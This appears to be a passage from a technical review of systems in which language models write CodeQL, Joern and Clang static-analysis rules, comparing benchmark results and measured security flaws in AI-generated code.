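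A rule that runs but detects nothing is more dangerous, because it produces no error message. Suppose a model wrote the invoice rule with argument 2 of `execute` as the sink. The rule would run normally but miss the flaw. Only a test on code with a known flaw would reveal the mistake.

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and some later models make fewer of the simple errors. Wang and colleagues gave 20 vulnerabilities from 2025 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a model use tools and work in steps. With Claude Sonnet 4 and none of QLCoder's additional tools, 95% of the CodeQL rules compiled, but only 10% detected the flaw without flagging the repaired code. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's equivalent agent, 35% of the rules compiled and none succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4 could usually write valid CodeQL, so its main difficulty was now describing the flaw correctly in the rule.

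### MoCQ: from several examples to one rule

MoCQ writes one rule for each type of vulnerability. It starts with a description of the type and a set of known flaws, which came from ten projects per type in the main experiment. Li and colleagues mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Joern.

The first step is to shrink the rule language, because Joern and CodeQL each have thousands of operations, too many for a model to use reliably. MoCQ has a model summarise each operation from the tool's documentation and source code, then choose a core set with the help of about 16 existing rules. This removes 48% of Joern's operations and 55% of CodeQL's. Little is lost, because the languages contain many duplicates. Of 50 removed Joern operations that the researchers examined, 45 had an equivalent in the core set. Removing another 10% at random left the model unable to write many rules it had written before.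 MoCQ gives the model the core set and a short grammar in a standard notation, which is more common in training data than Joern's own language.

The model then writes a separate rule for each known flaw. It first divides the work into smaller tasks. For prototype pollution, the tasks are finding code that changes an object's property, checking whether the user controls the property's name, examining the name itself, and looking for sanitizers.

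MoCQ runs the rule on the project that contains the known flaw and records what happens inside it. It divides the rule into blocks B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ and saves the value of each variable after each block:

S_j = {var = val_j | var ∈ B_≤j}

S_j contains every variable the rule has used up to block j, with its value at that point. The model receives only the values related to the known flaw, because the full record of a large project would be too long.

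Suppose a rule for the invoice application has three blocks. The first finds all calls to `execute`, the second takes argument 1 of each, and the third keeps the arguments that data from `request.form.get` can reach. The application uses `request.args.get` instead, so the rule finds nothing. A simple test would show only that the rule missed the flaw. The record of each block's output shows that `sql` on line 8 was still present after the second block and disappeared in the third, so the error must be in the description of the source.

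The model repairs the rule and MoCQ runs it again, for up to 5,000 attempts. If the rule has a syntax error, MoCQ reports which part of the grammar the rule violates. If the rule uses a name that does not exist, MoCQ searches for similar names, so it could suggest `<operator>.assignment` to a model that wrote `assignment`.

Once the rule detects its example, MoCQ refines it to remove false alarms. It treats every alert that does not match a known flaw as false and prompts the model to exclude it. Li and colleagues tried to collect all known flaws in each project to make this assumption safer. But if a project contains an undiscovered flaw, this step can make the rule miss it.

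MoCQ next makes the rule more general. It looks for signs that the rule fits only its example, such as an exact variable name or an unusually long chain of nested expressions. If it finds any, it asks the model to identify the rule's purpose and express it more broadly. Finally, the model merges the rules for all the examples into one, which MoCQ tests on every example. If the merged rule misses an example, it goes back for repair.

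Li and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system and measured the effect on projects that had played no part in writing the rules:

| Version of MoCQ | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 |
| Full rule language instead of the core set | 0.33 |
| No removal of false alarms | 0.30 |
| No generalisation | 0.29 |
| Complete, with GPT-4o | 0.40 |

Each of the three steps makes a large difference. GPT-4o, which had almost never produced a working rule unaided, did better inside the complete system than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with any one of the steps missing. The researchers did not test a version without the execution records, so it is unclear how much those contribute.

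MoCQ took between 5 and 25 hours per type of vulnerability, or about 0.9 hours per example. The version histories of rules written by experts often span days or weeks, but they do not record how many hours the experts worked, so they give only a rough idea of the time saved.

The process also required human work. The researchers chose which parts of each tool's source code the model would summarise. They also modified Joern, because it did not correctly link references to functions with the functions' definitions. The models' rules relied on those links being correct, as rules written by human experts tend to. A team that uses an unmodified version of Joern may therefore see more failures.

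### QLCoder: from one repair to one rule

QLCoder needs only one known vulnerability, but that vulnerability must already have been repaired. It uses Claude Sonnet 4, working in Claude Code, to write a CodeQL rule for the vulnerability from the CVE description and the versions of the project before and after the repair.

Wang and colleagues define success precisely. Let G_vuln and G_fixed be the data-flow graphs of the two versions, and let ΔV be the nodes that belong to code the repair changed. For a rule Q, ⟦Q⟧(G) is the set of paths that the rule reports in graph G. The rule has to run without errors and meet two conditions:

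∃π ∈ ⟦Q⟧(G_vuln) such that π ∩ ΔV ≠ ∅

∀π ∈ ⟦Q⟧(G_fixed): π ∩ ΔV = ∅

A rule counts as successful if it reports at least one path through the changed code in the vulnerable version and none in the repaired version. In the invoice application, the rule would have to report a path through the old line 7, where the number enters the query text, and no path through the new lines 7 and 8. Alerts elsewhere in the project don't affect the result, so a rule could raise many false alarms in both versions and still count as successful.

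QLCoder first gives the model a template with gaps for the source, sink, sanitizer and any unusual steps the data takes. The model then has up to 50 turns to fill the gaps using two tools. One is a language server, the kind of program that suggests completions and underlines errors in a code editor. It catches names that don't exist in the installed version of CodeQL. The other is a searchable database of CodeQL's documentation, sample rules, descriptions of the CVE and CWE, and pieces of the project's syntax tree.

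At the end of these turns, QLCoder compiles the rule and runs it on both versions of the project. The model receives a report listing compilation errors, the number of results in each version, and the changed functions that the rule flagged or missed. The next round starts with the old rule and the report, but without the earlier conversation. QLCoder stops after a success or ten rounds.

The researchers had tried giving the model more freedom. When it could compile and run rules at any time, it did so too often, and each run was slow. Web searches and conversation kept from earlier rounds filled its context with irrelevant material. When it had many tools, it chose badly among them.

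One published report concerns AntiSamy, a library that removes dangerous content from web pages. In the second round, the rule compiled and flagged the right function, but produced eight results in both versions. The report included an instruction for the model to add more specific conditions.

The report did not mention a deeper problem with the rule. The rule's sources included text in the program that looked like an attack, such as a style tag that runs a script when the page loads, and its sanitizer was an assertion that a page does not contain certain text. Both usually belong to a project's tests, while a real attacker's text comes from outside the program. Someone reading the rule would probably notice this kind of mistake, but could not detect it from counts of results.

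To see which parts of QLCoder mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time on 20 CVEs:

| Version of QLCoder | Successful rules | Rules that detected the flaw in the vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55% | 80% |
| No language server | 25% | 55% |
| No documentation or sample rules | 20% | 55% |
| No pieces of the syntax tree | 25% | 80% |
| Claude Code with the feedback reports only | 10% | 55% |

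Each CVE accounts for five percentage points, so the differences among the three middle rows mean little, but the drop from 55% to 10% is large enough to matter. The last version still received a report after every round, so feedback alone was not enough. It detected the flaw in more than half of the cases but usually still flagged the code after the repair. The model apparently found it easier to recognise dangerous code than to describe what makes similar code safe.

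On the 20 CVEs from 2025, QLCoder raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 10% to 35%. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort improved from 0% to 20%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of rules that compiled rose from 35% to 75%, but none succeeded. The tools seem to help any model write valid CodeQL, but a successful rule also requires a model that understands the vulnerability.

Across the 176 vulnerabilities in the main experiment, QLCoder averaged about 62 minutes and $2.90 per attempt, with individual costs ranging from $0.64 to $5.76. It succeeded on 94, so each successful rule required about $5.40 and nearly two hours of running time, including the failed attempts. About 97% of the runs that finished within 50 minutes succeeded, and Wang and colleagues suggest stopping at that point. This would save money on attempts that would fail anyway, but it would also lose some rules that would have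 succeeded later.

DNA also starts from a CVE and its repair, but it uses a conventional program to correct the mistakes models make most often, such as using CodeQL names that do not exist. A model then repairs the remaining errors using a language server and the documentation for the right version of CodeQL. In 54 runs on 11 CVEs, this raised the share of rules that compiled from 12.0% to 44.4%. QLCoder's final rules all compiled, but it worked only on Java projects. Many of DNA's projects were in C or C++, where macros, which rewrite the code before compilation, make rules harder to get right.

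The fixed corrections are attractive for a team that writes many rules, because they take almost no compute to run and always treat the same mistake in the same way. However, they cannot correct a valid rule that checks for the wrong thing.

### What models from 2026 can do

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of newer models. Its 300 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in five language groups. For each task, an agent had 50 minutes to write a plug-in for the Clang Static Analyzer if the project was in C or C++, or a CodeQL rule if it was in another language. The agent received the repair, the affected functions, documentation and example rules. The researchers combined seven models with three agent programs, which manage a model's tools and steps.

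On average, 32% of attempts passed. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the agent program OpenCode, passed 45% of the time. The same model passed 35% of the time in Claude Code, so the agent program mattered about as much as the choice among several of the models.

Submissions did much better at the earlier stages. On average, 78% compiled, and 74% also distinguished the vulnerable version from the repaired one, which is roughly QLCoder's criterion for success. To pass, a submission also had to describe the actual cause of the flaw, rather than just encode details of the example, and avoid too many false alarms on the project's main code. With GPT-5.6 in the agent program Hermes, all submissions compiled and 64% distinguished the versions, but only 23% passed.

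Part of this gap may come from the grading, because another model, Claude Opus 5, judged the quality of the submissions and the agents' work. On the other hand, the tasks may have been easier than average, because He and colleagues kept only those for which an agent had already succeeded within three attempts, with a person revising its instructions after failures. Even so, the results suggest a team should not accept a rule merely because it flags the flawed code and not the repaired version.

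Good examples can make a model much more likely to write a rule that works. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports on 50 tasks in which agents had to change a CodeQL rule for Java to remove a particular false alarm. Without examples, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code each succeeded in 28% of the tasks, and most of their rules did not compile. When the researchers gave them patterns from earlier successful changes, Codex succeeded in 56% and Claude Code in 62%. At least 90% of these rules compiled, so the remaining failures were mostly rules that ran but did not remove the alarm. A team could collect similar patterns as it corrects its own rules.

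Better feedback may also help. *Beyond Compilation Feedback* (2026) argues that compilation errors and test results describe only the symptoms of a bad plug-in, and proposes giving the model information that the Clang analyser already computes, such as the control-flow graph and the values it infers for variables. MoCQ's execution records serve a similar purpose for Joern rules.

All of these systems need a known vulnerability, a repair or an existing rule to start. A team with a large amount of new AI-written code may have none of these for the flaws that matter most. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) presents SESAA, a system that can start without them. Claude Sonnet 5 writes a set of Joern rules from scratch and runs them on a body of code. A critic model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judges whether each alert is real and reviews part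 of the code for flaws that the rules missed.

Each suspected mistake becomes a ticket. The first model can resolve a ticket by changing a rule, or it can argue that the critic is wrong. After each set of changes, SESAA scores the rules and keeps the best set so far. The score combines p, the average share of alerts that the critic considers real, with c, the share of its suspected misses that the rules now catch:

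F = min(1, √(p × c) × (1 + a))

The bonus a rises with the number of alerts, reaching 0.05 at ten, which discourages rules that raise few or no alerts. With p = 0.80, c = 0.50 and at least ten alerts, the score is √0.40 × 1.05, or about 0.66. If the model tightened its rules until p reached 1.00 but c fell to 0.30, the score would drop to about 0.58, so SESAA would keep the earlier set.

SESAA did well on an artificial Python benchmark and moderately well in a small pilot on real projects. The final rules run without either model. But the score measures agreement with the critic, and a flaw the critic does not recognise won't create a ticket or lower the score.

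The models can also agree on a repair that is too broad. One of SESAA's rules looked for injection into XPath, a language for selecting parts of an XML document, and the critic objected to alerts on safe code. The first model added two exceptions, each explained in a comment. As printed in the paper, one exception ignores a call if the surrounding function contains an escaped quotation mark anywhere, even if the program never applies the escaping to the user's data. The other ignores any call that contains `name=`, because the safe examples passed the user's value in a parameter with that name. A call that passed one value safely as `name` but inserted another directly into the query would therefore raise no alert. Melo and colleagues present this as the kind of repair an engineer would make, but an engineer reviewing it should ask for narrower exceptions.

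## Testing a rule before relying on it

QLCoder's acceptance test needs only one vulnerability fix. To pass, a rule must flag the changed code in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. The test catches many bad rules, but a rule can pass even if it matches little more than the example it came from.

For the invoice application, a model could write this rule:

```
SOURCE:     any value read from the web request
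SINK:       argument 1 of any call to build_sql
SANITIZER:  none
```

In the flawed version, the invoice number reaches `build_sql` on line 7, which the repair changed, so the rule raises an alert in the right place. The repaired version never calls the helper, so the rule raises no alert and passes the test. But the rule relies on the helper's name and checks nothing about the database. It would miss the same insecure helper if it were named `make_query`, and it would still flag every call to `build_sql` even if someone made that function safe by having it convert its argument to an integer.

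A system that rewards rules only for telling two versions of a project apart may well produce rules that depend on project-specific names, since these are an easy way to distinguish the versions. In CheckerBench, fewer than half of the submissions that told the two versions apart also passed the stricter checks. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, a later version of the MoCQ study, reports that KNighter's plug-ins often relied on exact names from the code they were based on. MoCQ's own rules tended to do the same. When the researchers switched off the step that generalizes rules, the F1 score for prototype pollution fell from 0.69 to 0.28.

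Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test also accepts rules that raise false alarms elsewhere in the project. They explain that requiring precision might have made it harder to produce any rules.

### A harder test

The table shows how the rule that names `build_sql` and the broader rule would perform on seven versions of the invoice code. The broader rule's sink is the query text passed to `execute`, and its sanitizer is conversion to an integer.

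| Version of the code | Vulnerable? | Rule naming `build_sql` | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Alert | Alert |
| Repaired with a bound parameter | No | No alert | No alert |
| Helper renamed `make_query` | Yes | Missed | Alert |
| Query text put together inside `show_invoice` | Yes | Missed | Alert |
| `build_sql(str(int(number)))` | No | False alarm | No alert |
| `int(number)` on a line of its own before the query | No | False alarm | False alarm |
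| Value bound, but quotation marks around the placeholder | Yes | Missed | Missed |

QLCoder's test covers only the top two rows, where the rules do equally well, but they perform differently on the next three. In the sixth version, the conversion stops the attack before the query runs, but the broader rule still raises an alert because the query uses the original `number` rather than the result of the conversion. Neither rule finds the flaw in the last version, where the query text is a fixed string.

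A team can build such a test from flaws in other projects, altered copies of known flaws, and safe code that resembles flawed code.

Testing a rule on flaws in other projects shows whether it works on code that was not used to write it. MoCQ divided its test material by project rather than by flaw, because flaws in the same project tend to resemble one another. A team can do the same with CVEs of the relevant type. It should keep some projects back until the rule is finished. If it changes the rule after seeing the results, it needs new projects for the next test, because the old ones have now been used to write the rule. If the rule is meant for AI-written code, some of the test cases should be AI-written too.

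Altered copies of vulnerable code are useful when few other examples exist. Someone can rename functions and variables, move code into or out of a helper, or join strings differently. Renaming is especially informative for a graph rule because the alerts should stay the same if the new names are consistent and library functions keep their names. Any change in the alerts shows that the rule depends on a name. Models that judge code directly also need this test. *LLMxCPG* notes that learned detectors perform significantly worse after simple code changes. A language model can write the altered copies, but someone has to confirm that each is still vulnerable, ideally by running an attack against it.

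Testing a rule on safe code that resembles vulnerable code shows how often it raises false alarms. Repairs from other projects are a good source of such code because developers fix the same flaw in different ways. One might bind a parameter, another convert the value to a number, and a third accept only values from a fixed list. A rule whose author saw only one of these repairs may flag the others.

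The number of cases matters too. If a rule really finds a share r of all flaws of its type, the chance that it finds every one of n independent test cases is rⁿ. A rule with a recall of 0.70 would find all five flaws in a small test about 17% of the time, but all ten in a larger test only about 3% of the time. If a rule finds all n flaws, a 95% lower bound for its recall is

r = 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 0.55 for five flaws, 0.74 for ten and 0.86 for twenty. The rule must catch 59 flaws without a miss to reach 0.95. The calculation assumes that the test flaws are a random sample of those the rule will encounter, which is rarely true. Ten altered copies of one flaw provide much less evidence than ten flaws from different projects.

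The team should also check that the rule finishes in a reasonable time, since a timeout can look like a clean scan. MoCQ's merged rules took 21.6 hours of processor time to scan all the test projects. The separate rules for each example took more than 130 hours when run one after another, and the scans for four types of vulnerability reached the 24-hour limit.

### What a person can see in a rule

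Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so a person should also read the rule. One of QLCoder's rules concerns local-s3, a Java project that accepted XML documents from users. An XML document can contain a document type definition, which can make the program reading it fetch material from elsewhere. An attacker could use this to make the server request internal resources and leak their contents. The developers fixed this by disabling support for these definitions.

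The rule's source is the body of a web request, obtained through `getBody`. Its sink is `XmlMapper.readValue`, which parses the XML, and its sanitizer is the setting that disables document type definitions. The rule also describes how the program builds and configures the parser, because that code is spread across several files.

A reader can check each part of the rule against the libraries' documentation: whether an outsider can control what `getBody` returns, whether `readValue` processes these definitions by default, and whether the setting stops it. The reader should also check that the sanitizer applies only to the parser that handles the user's document. Otherwise, the setting on one parser could suppress the alert for an unsafe parser elsewhere in the program.

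A reader can also look for names that belong to a single project, such as `build_sql`, and for exceptions that are too broad, like the one in SESAA's rule that ignored any call containing `name=`. Another thing to check is whether the sanitizer section is missing. Of the 123 rules that MoCQ wrote for individual examples, 83 checked for sanitizers. The other 40 were not necessarily wrong, since some memory errors involve no sanitizer, but if a rule targets an injection flaw, a reader should ask why it has no such section. The rules averaged 89 lines, so someone who knows the language can read one carefully without too much work.

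A source or sink that the rule leaves out is much harder to notice. A reader of the local-s3 rule would have to know already that a program also receives XML in uploaded files, or that it uses a second parser with a different name, because neither fact can be learned from the rule's text.

Even specialists overlook such gaps. MoCQ's researchers compared its rules with those that experts had written for the same tools and, in some cases, refined several times. PHP ignores case in the names of its built-in operations, so `eCHo` works like `echo`, but none of the experts' PHP rules allowed for this. The researchers counted 46 operations that MoCQ's rules covered and the experts' did not. Of these, 34 are ways for PHP to rebuild stored objects from one archive format, phar, so the total overstates the variety. The tools' maintainers have so far adopted five of the 46.

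In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CodeQL's ready-made rules on 50 known memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. CodeQL found three. After the researchers added the names of the functions that each project uses to reserve and release memory, such as the Linux kernel's `nlmsg_new`, it found 28. A reader could have checked every function listed in the original rules without noticing that `nlmsg_new` was missing.

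Someone who knows the project is probably the best person to fill such gaps, because the missing functions are often the project's own. A model can also suggest candidates. When MoCQ spent about an hour revising an expert's rule for prototype pollution, the new version found three flaws that the original had missed. The model's suggestions need the same checks as the rest of the rule.

### MoCQ on projects it had not seen

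The MoCQ study collected 555 known vulnerabilities of 12 types in C and C++, Java, PHP and JavaScript. It used 212 to write rules and kept the other 343, all from different projects, for testing. In this version of the experiment, MoCQ had at most 20 attempts at each example. The researchers ran the finished rules in Joern, along with Joern rules written by human experts.

| Rules | Flaws found, of 343 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
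|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCQ | 269 | 197 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Human experts | 222 | 184 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Both together | 292 | 229 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

MoCQ's rules found more flaws than the experts' rules, with about the same precision. They found 70 flaws that the experts' rules missed, but missed 23 that the experts' rules found. A team that already has a good set of rules should therefore add model-written rules to it rather than replace it. The researchers credit MoCQ with picking up details of a programming language, and the experts with understanding attacks that take several steps, such as SQL injection in which the program stores the harmful text and uses it later.

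For comparison, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had written the rules, whether each source file was vulnerable. They ran this test three times and took the majority verdict. The model found 185 of the flaws and raised 182 false alarms, a worse result than its rules had achieved. However, it saw only one file at a time, which made flaws that span several files much harder to find.

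The overall precision combines very different results across languages. In C and C++, MoCQ's rules found 108 of 138 flaws with 26 false alarms, a precision of 0.81. In the other three languages, they found 161 of 205 with 171 false alarms, so fewer than half of the alerts were real. The C and C++ result probably overstates the rules' precision, because many of those test cases were single functions rather than complete programs and had little other code that could trigger a false alarm. Only five of the 77 use-after-free flaws, where a program uses memory it has already released, came from complete projects. In those projects, the rules found four flaws and raised six false alarms.

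Some individual rules were much worse. The rule for PHP type juggling, in which PHP converts values in unexpected ways when it compares them, found four of six flaws and raised 22 false alarms. The rule for JavaScript command injection found all five flaws but raised 17 false alarms. A team should accept or reject each rule on its own results, because a good average can include rules it would not want to use.

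The published figures also contain some inconsistencies. For Java command injection, the combined rules raised 30 false alarms but MoCQ's rules alone raised 35, which is impossible if the combined set contains all the rules. The study also reports an average F1 of 0.51 for MoCQ across the 12 types, but the counts behind the table give 0.59. Neither problem changes the overall picture, but both are reasons not to read much into small differences.

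The choice of checker made a larger difference. In Joern, MoCQ's rules found 105 of the 132 Java flaws with 81 false alarms. In CodeQL, its rules found 55 with 256 false alarms when they used CodeQL's own lists of sources and sinks. With the same lists, CodeQL's ready-made rules found 37 flaws with 254 false alarms. MoCQ's rules may have done worse in CodeQL partly because its language is harder for models. A team that tests a rule in one checker cannot assume that a translation will do as well in another.

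The researchers also ran MoCQ's rules on current software and reported 25 new vulnerabilities. Developers had confirmed 14, fixed five of those, and were still reviewing the other 11. These results show that the rules can be useful outside a benchmark, but they don't measure recall.

### QLCoder's scores

QLCoder succeeded on 94 of 176 CVEs (53.4%). Its success rate was 64.6% for path traversal and 50.0% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their script. The rate was 38.8% for types of weakness with at most four CVEs in the collection. The lower rate for rare types is a drawback for a team that wants new rules mainly for unusual flaws because ready-made rules are more likely to cover common ones.

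All these vulnerabilities are public, so the model may have seen them and their fixes in training. Holding out whole projects, as MoCQ did, does not prevent this. Wang and colleagues therefore compared success rates by date and found 57.7% for CVEs from before 2025 and 46.2% for those from 2025. The later group contains only 65 CVEs, so the difference could be chance. The comparison is also an imperfect test of memorization, because the model's training data ran to March 2025 and some of the 2025 CVEs may predate that cutoff.

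The study's most striking result is a comparison with existing rules on 130 CVEs that all three systems could handle:

| System | Recall | Average precision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLCoder | 80.0% | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| CodeQL's ready-made rules | 20.0% | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| IRIS | 35.4% | 0.031 | 0.048 |

The comparison is uneven because QLCoder used each CVE's description and fix to write a separate rule for it, and Wang and colleagues then scored the rule on that same CVE. CodeQL's rules and IRIS had to find the flaw without information about which one to look for.

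The definition of precision adds to the advantage. In the notation of QLCoder's acceptance test, it is

Prec(Q) = |{π ∈ ⟦Q⟧(G_vuln) : π ∩ ΔV ≠ ∅}| / |⟦Q⟧(G_vuln)|

Precision here is the share of reported paths that go through the code the repair changed. Every other alert counts as false, even if it points to a real flaw. Suppose a project contains ten path-traversal flaws and the repair fixes one. A general rule that reports one path for each flaw, and nothing else, has a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18, while a rule that finds only the repaired flaw scores 1.00 on both. The general rule is better for a team that wants to find all ten.

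A fairer comparison would be to run each of QLCoder's rules on other projects that contain the same type of flaw. Wang and colleagues report only one such success, where a single rule led to the discovery of two previously unknown bugs in two other repositories. They do not report recall for rules used on other projects.

The scores are more informative about regression testing, where a team wants an alert if a repaired flaw comes back. There, a rule only has to detect the original flaw in the original project, and a rule that passes QLCoder's test has done so. The rule that names `build_sql` would work as long as the flaw returned through the same helper. A team would need to run the harder test on such a rule before using it to search new code.

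### KNighter and IRIS in an outside test

The results for MoCQ and QLCoder come from their developers. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran a more independent study, though it covers neither system. They tested five specialised systems that use language models, including KNighter and IRIS, along with two general coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four conventional tools.

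The first part of the study used 265 known flaws of eight types, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. A tool got credit only if it reported the vulnerable place itself. The second part used recent versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, where nobody knew how many flaws remained. The researchers took up to 300 alerts per tool and project, 6,442 in total, and had Codex judge whether each was real. They checked 621 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 94%.

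The table gives the results for KNighter and IRIS with GPT-5.4. IRIS and Semgrep did not cover one type of Java flaw, so their totals are smaller.

| Tool | Known C and C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | False alerts in current C and C++ code | False alerts in current Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNighter | 0 of 110 | – | 96% | – |
| IRIS | – | 33 of 105 | – | 79% |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 86% | 77% |
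| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 100% | 93% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | – | 86% | – |
| SpotBugs | – | 23 of 155 | – | 86% |
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 74% | 82% |

KNighter did much better in the MoCQ study, where its plug-ins found 57 of 138 C and C++ flaws. Differences in set-up explain at least part of the gap. MoCQ's researchers gave KNighter 74 examples of the same two types of flaw that they tested, and it produced working plug-ins for 28. Li, Jiang and colleagues used plug-ins based on 18 repairs from KNighter's original study and ran them on complete repositories. Those plug-ins raised no alerts on the known flaws. In most cases they lacked the relevant functions or did not examine the relevant places. In 13 cases they included the right functions, but their conditions were too narrow to match the flaw. The `make_query`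 example showed the same problem on a smaller scale.

The plug-ins did find some apparent flaws in current code. Those written by o3-mini, KNighter's original model, raised 48 alerts, nine of which Codex judged real. Those written by GPT-5.4 raised 270 alerts, 12 of which were judged real. The stronger model's plug-ins therefore found three more apparent flaws but raised 219 more false alarms.

IRIS has had more outside testing than the other systems. Li, Dutta and Naik (2025), in *IRIS*, proposed it because conventional tools depend on people to specify sources and sinks. Three later studies compared it with CodeQL's ready-made rules, using collections of Java flaws that overlap:

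| Study | Recall of IRIS | Recall of CodeQL's ready-made rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 35% of 130 | 20% of 130 |
| MoCQ study | 52% of 132 | 28% of 132 |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 41% of 105 | 16% of 105 |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 31% of 105 | 16% of 105 |

The recall of IRIS varies considerably with the set-up, but each time it found about twice as many flaws as CodeQL alone, or slightly more. Model-written lists of sources and sinks therefore seem to improve detection, but they also lead to many false alarms. With GPT-4, 98% of the alerts IRIS raised on current code were false. With GPT-5.4, this fell to 79% and the number of alerts dropped by about 90%, but IRIS also found ten fewer of the known flaws.

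The general agents found far more known flaws than any conventional tool, which is a serious argument against relying on rules alone. Codex also had by far the lowest share of false alerts. It judged its own alerts, which could have biased that result, but it raised only 44, and the manual checks should have covered nearly all of them. Some of the known flaws may have been in the agents' training data, which could have inflated their recall. Most of the current code was too recent to have been in that data.

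There are still reasons to want rules. The agents' verdicts can change between runs, and scanning a project costs an average of $5.38 with Codex and $9.67 with Claude Code. The agents also tended to miss flaws in larger files. The study did not include any system that writes whole rules for Joern or CodeQL, so it does not show how such rules would compare with the agents.

A rule's precision in a benchmark seems to be a poor guide to its precision in use. MoCQ's rules had a precision of 0.58 on projects that the researchers chose because they contained known flaws. Suppose a rule finds 80% of flaws and raises 12 false alarms in every project of a certain size. In a project with 20 flaws, it raises 16 correct alerts, so its precision is 16/28, or about 0.57. In a project with one flaw, it still raises 12 false alarms but at most one correct alert, so its precision is at most 1/13, or about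 0.08.

A team therefore has to measure precision again on its own code. For example, it can run a new rule for a few weeks without showing developers the alerts, and have a specialist judge a sample of them. For AI-written code, the measured precision will depend heavily on how many flaws of the type the rule targets the code generator produces.

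## What checkers find in AI-generated code

Almost all the studies in this section ran ready-made rules on AI-generated code, so they show how well existing tools work on that code, but not how well a language model can write rules for it. No published study appears to test model-written graph rules directly on AI-generated code.

### The missing direct test

The test closest to this approach is *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which ran Semgrep rules written by a language-model agent on AI-generated code. The rules found 97.0% of the flaws in the tasks the agent had used to write them, but only 7.0% in tasks it had not seen. Ready-made rules found 36.7%, with a precision of 59.8%.

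The drop from 97% to 7% suggests that the rules described little more than their examples, as the rule that named `build_sql` did. MoCQ's rules did far better on unfamiliar projects, with a recall of 0.78. This may be partly because MoCQ generalises its rules and combines several examples into each. The two studies also used different checkers and kinds of code, so the 7% may not apply to model-written rules in general.

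In the pilot of Melo and colleagues' SESAA system, a language model wrote rules for Joern, a graph checker, from a snapshot of a Python project taken before a particular vulnerability existed. The researchers then tested whether the rules flagged the vulnerability once it appeared. The rules flagged 10 of 19 vulnerabilities, and nine of those 10 were flagged by rules written for the same project. A team would check new AI-written changes in much the same way, but the researchers chose these projects for their recorded vulnerabilities, not because an AI system had written them.

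AI-generated code often contains flaws of known types, and ready-made rules miss many of them. In human-written software, model-written rules have found flaws that experts' rules missed. Such rules could plausibly help with AI-generated code too, but combining the published figures would not show how much. Recall could rise or fall because some mistakes and libraries are more common in AI-generated code, and precision would change with the number of flaws.

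### How often AI-generated code is insecure

Han and colleagues measured this with security tests instead of a scanner. They gave 173 programming tasks from two benchmarks to six models with openly available weights. They counted a program as insecure if it passed the functional tests but failed at least one security test. The table shows insecure programs as a share of those that passed the functional tests:

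| Model | CWEval, 97 tasks | SecCodeBench, 76 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 34.9% | 61.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 26.1% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.5% | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 19.1% | 44.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.2% | 42.6% |

Every model's rate was at least 25 percentage points higher on SecCodeBench than on CWEval. This difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models on either benchmark. Both benchmarks use tasks in which it is easy to make a security mistake, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary AI-written code.

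The surrounding code also affects how secure the generated code is. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 145 tasks drawn from real CVEs in 51 projects. In each task, the vulnerable code was removed and a model rewrote it from a description of what it should do. Showing the model one insecure example from the project raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points. Withholding a relevant safeguard lowered the share of secure programs by up to 8.1 points. If models copy a project's old mistakes, a rule written from one of those mistakes may catch the copies, though the study did not test this.

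Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives results for eleven commercial models that the company tested on 80 tasks in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5 had the highest security pass rate, at 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 came next after GPT-5.5, at 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. The results do not include models released in the autumn.

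The average security pass rate across more than 100 models is 56%. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reports that it started at 55% and has hardly moved over four rounds of testing. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* shows that pass rates barely differ by model size, at 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones. They differ much more by type of weakness, and the pass rate for cross-site scripting was only 15%.

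Veracode sells static analysis and appears to have used its own scanner to test the code. eSecurity Planet describes the failures as code with a "detectable" vulnerability, which is consistent with this. If it did, the reported pass rate is too high where the scanner missed flaws and too low where it raised false alarms. Veracode also has a commercial interest in showing that AI-generated code needs scanning.

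### Scanners against human reviewers

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) show how inaccurate a scanner can be. They examined 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, ten per task. Each task targets one weakness from the CWE Top 25, a list of especially dangerous weaknesses. The model had already criticised and revised its own code.

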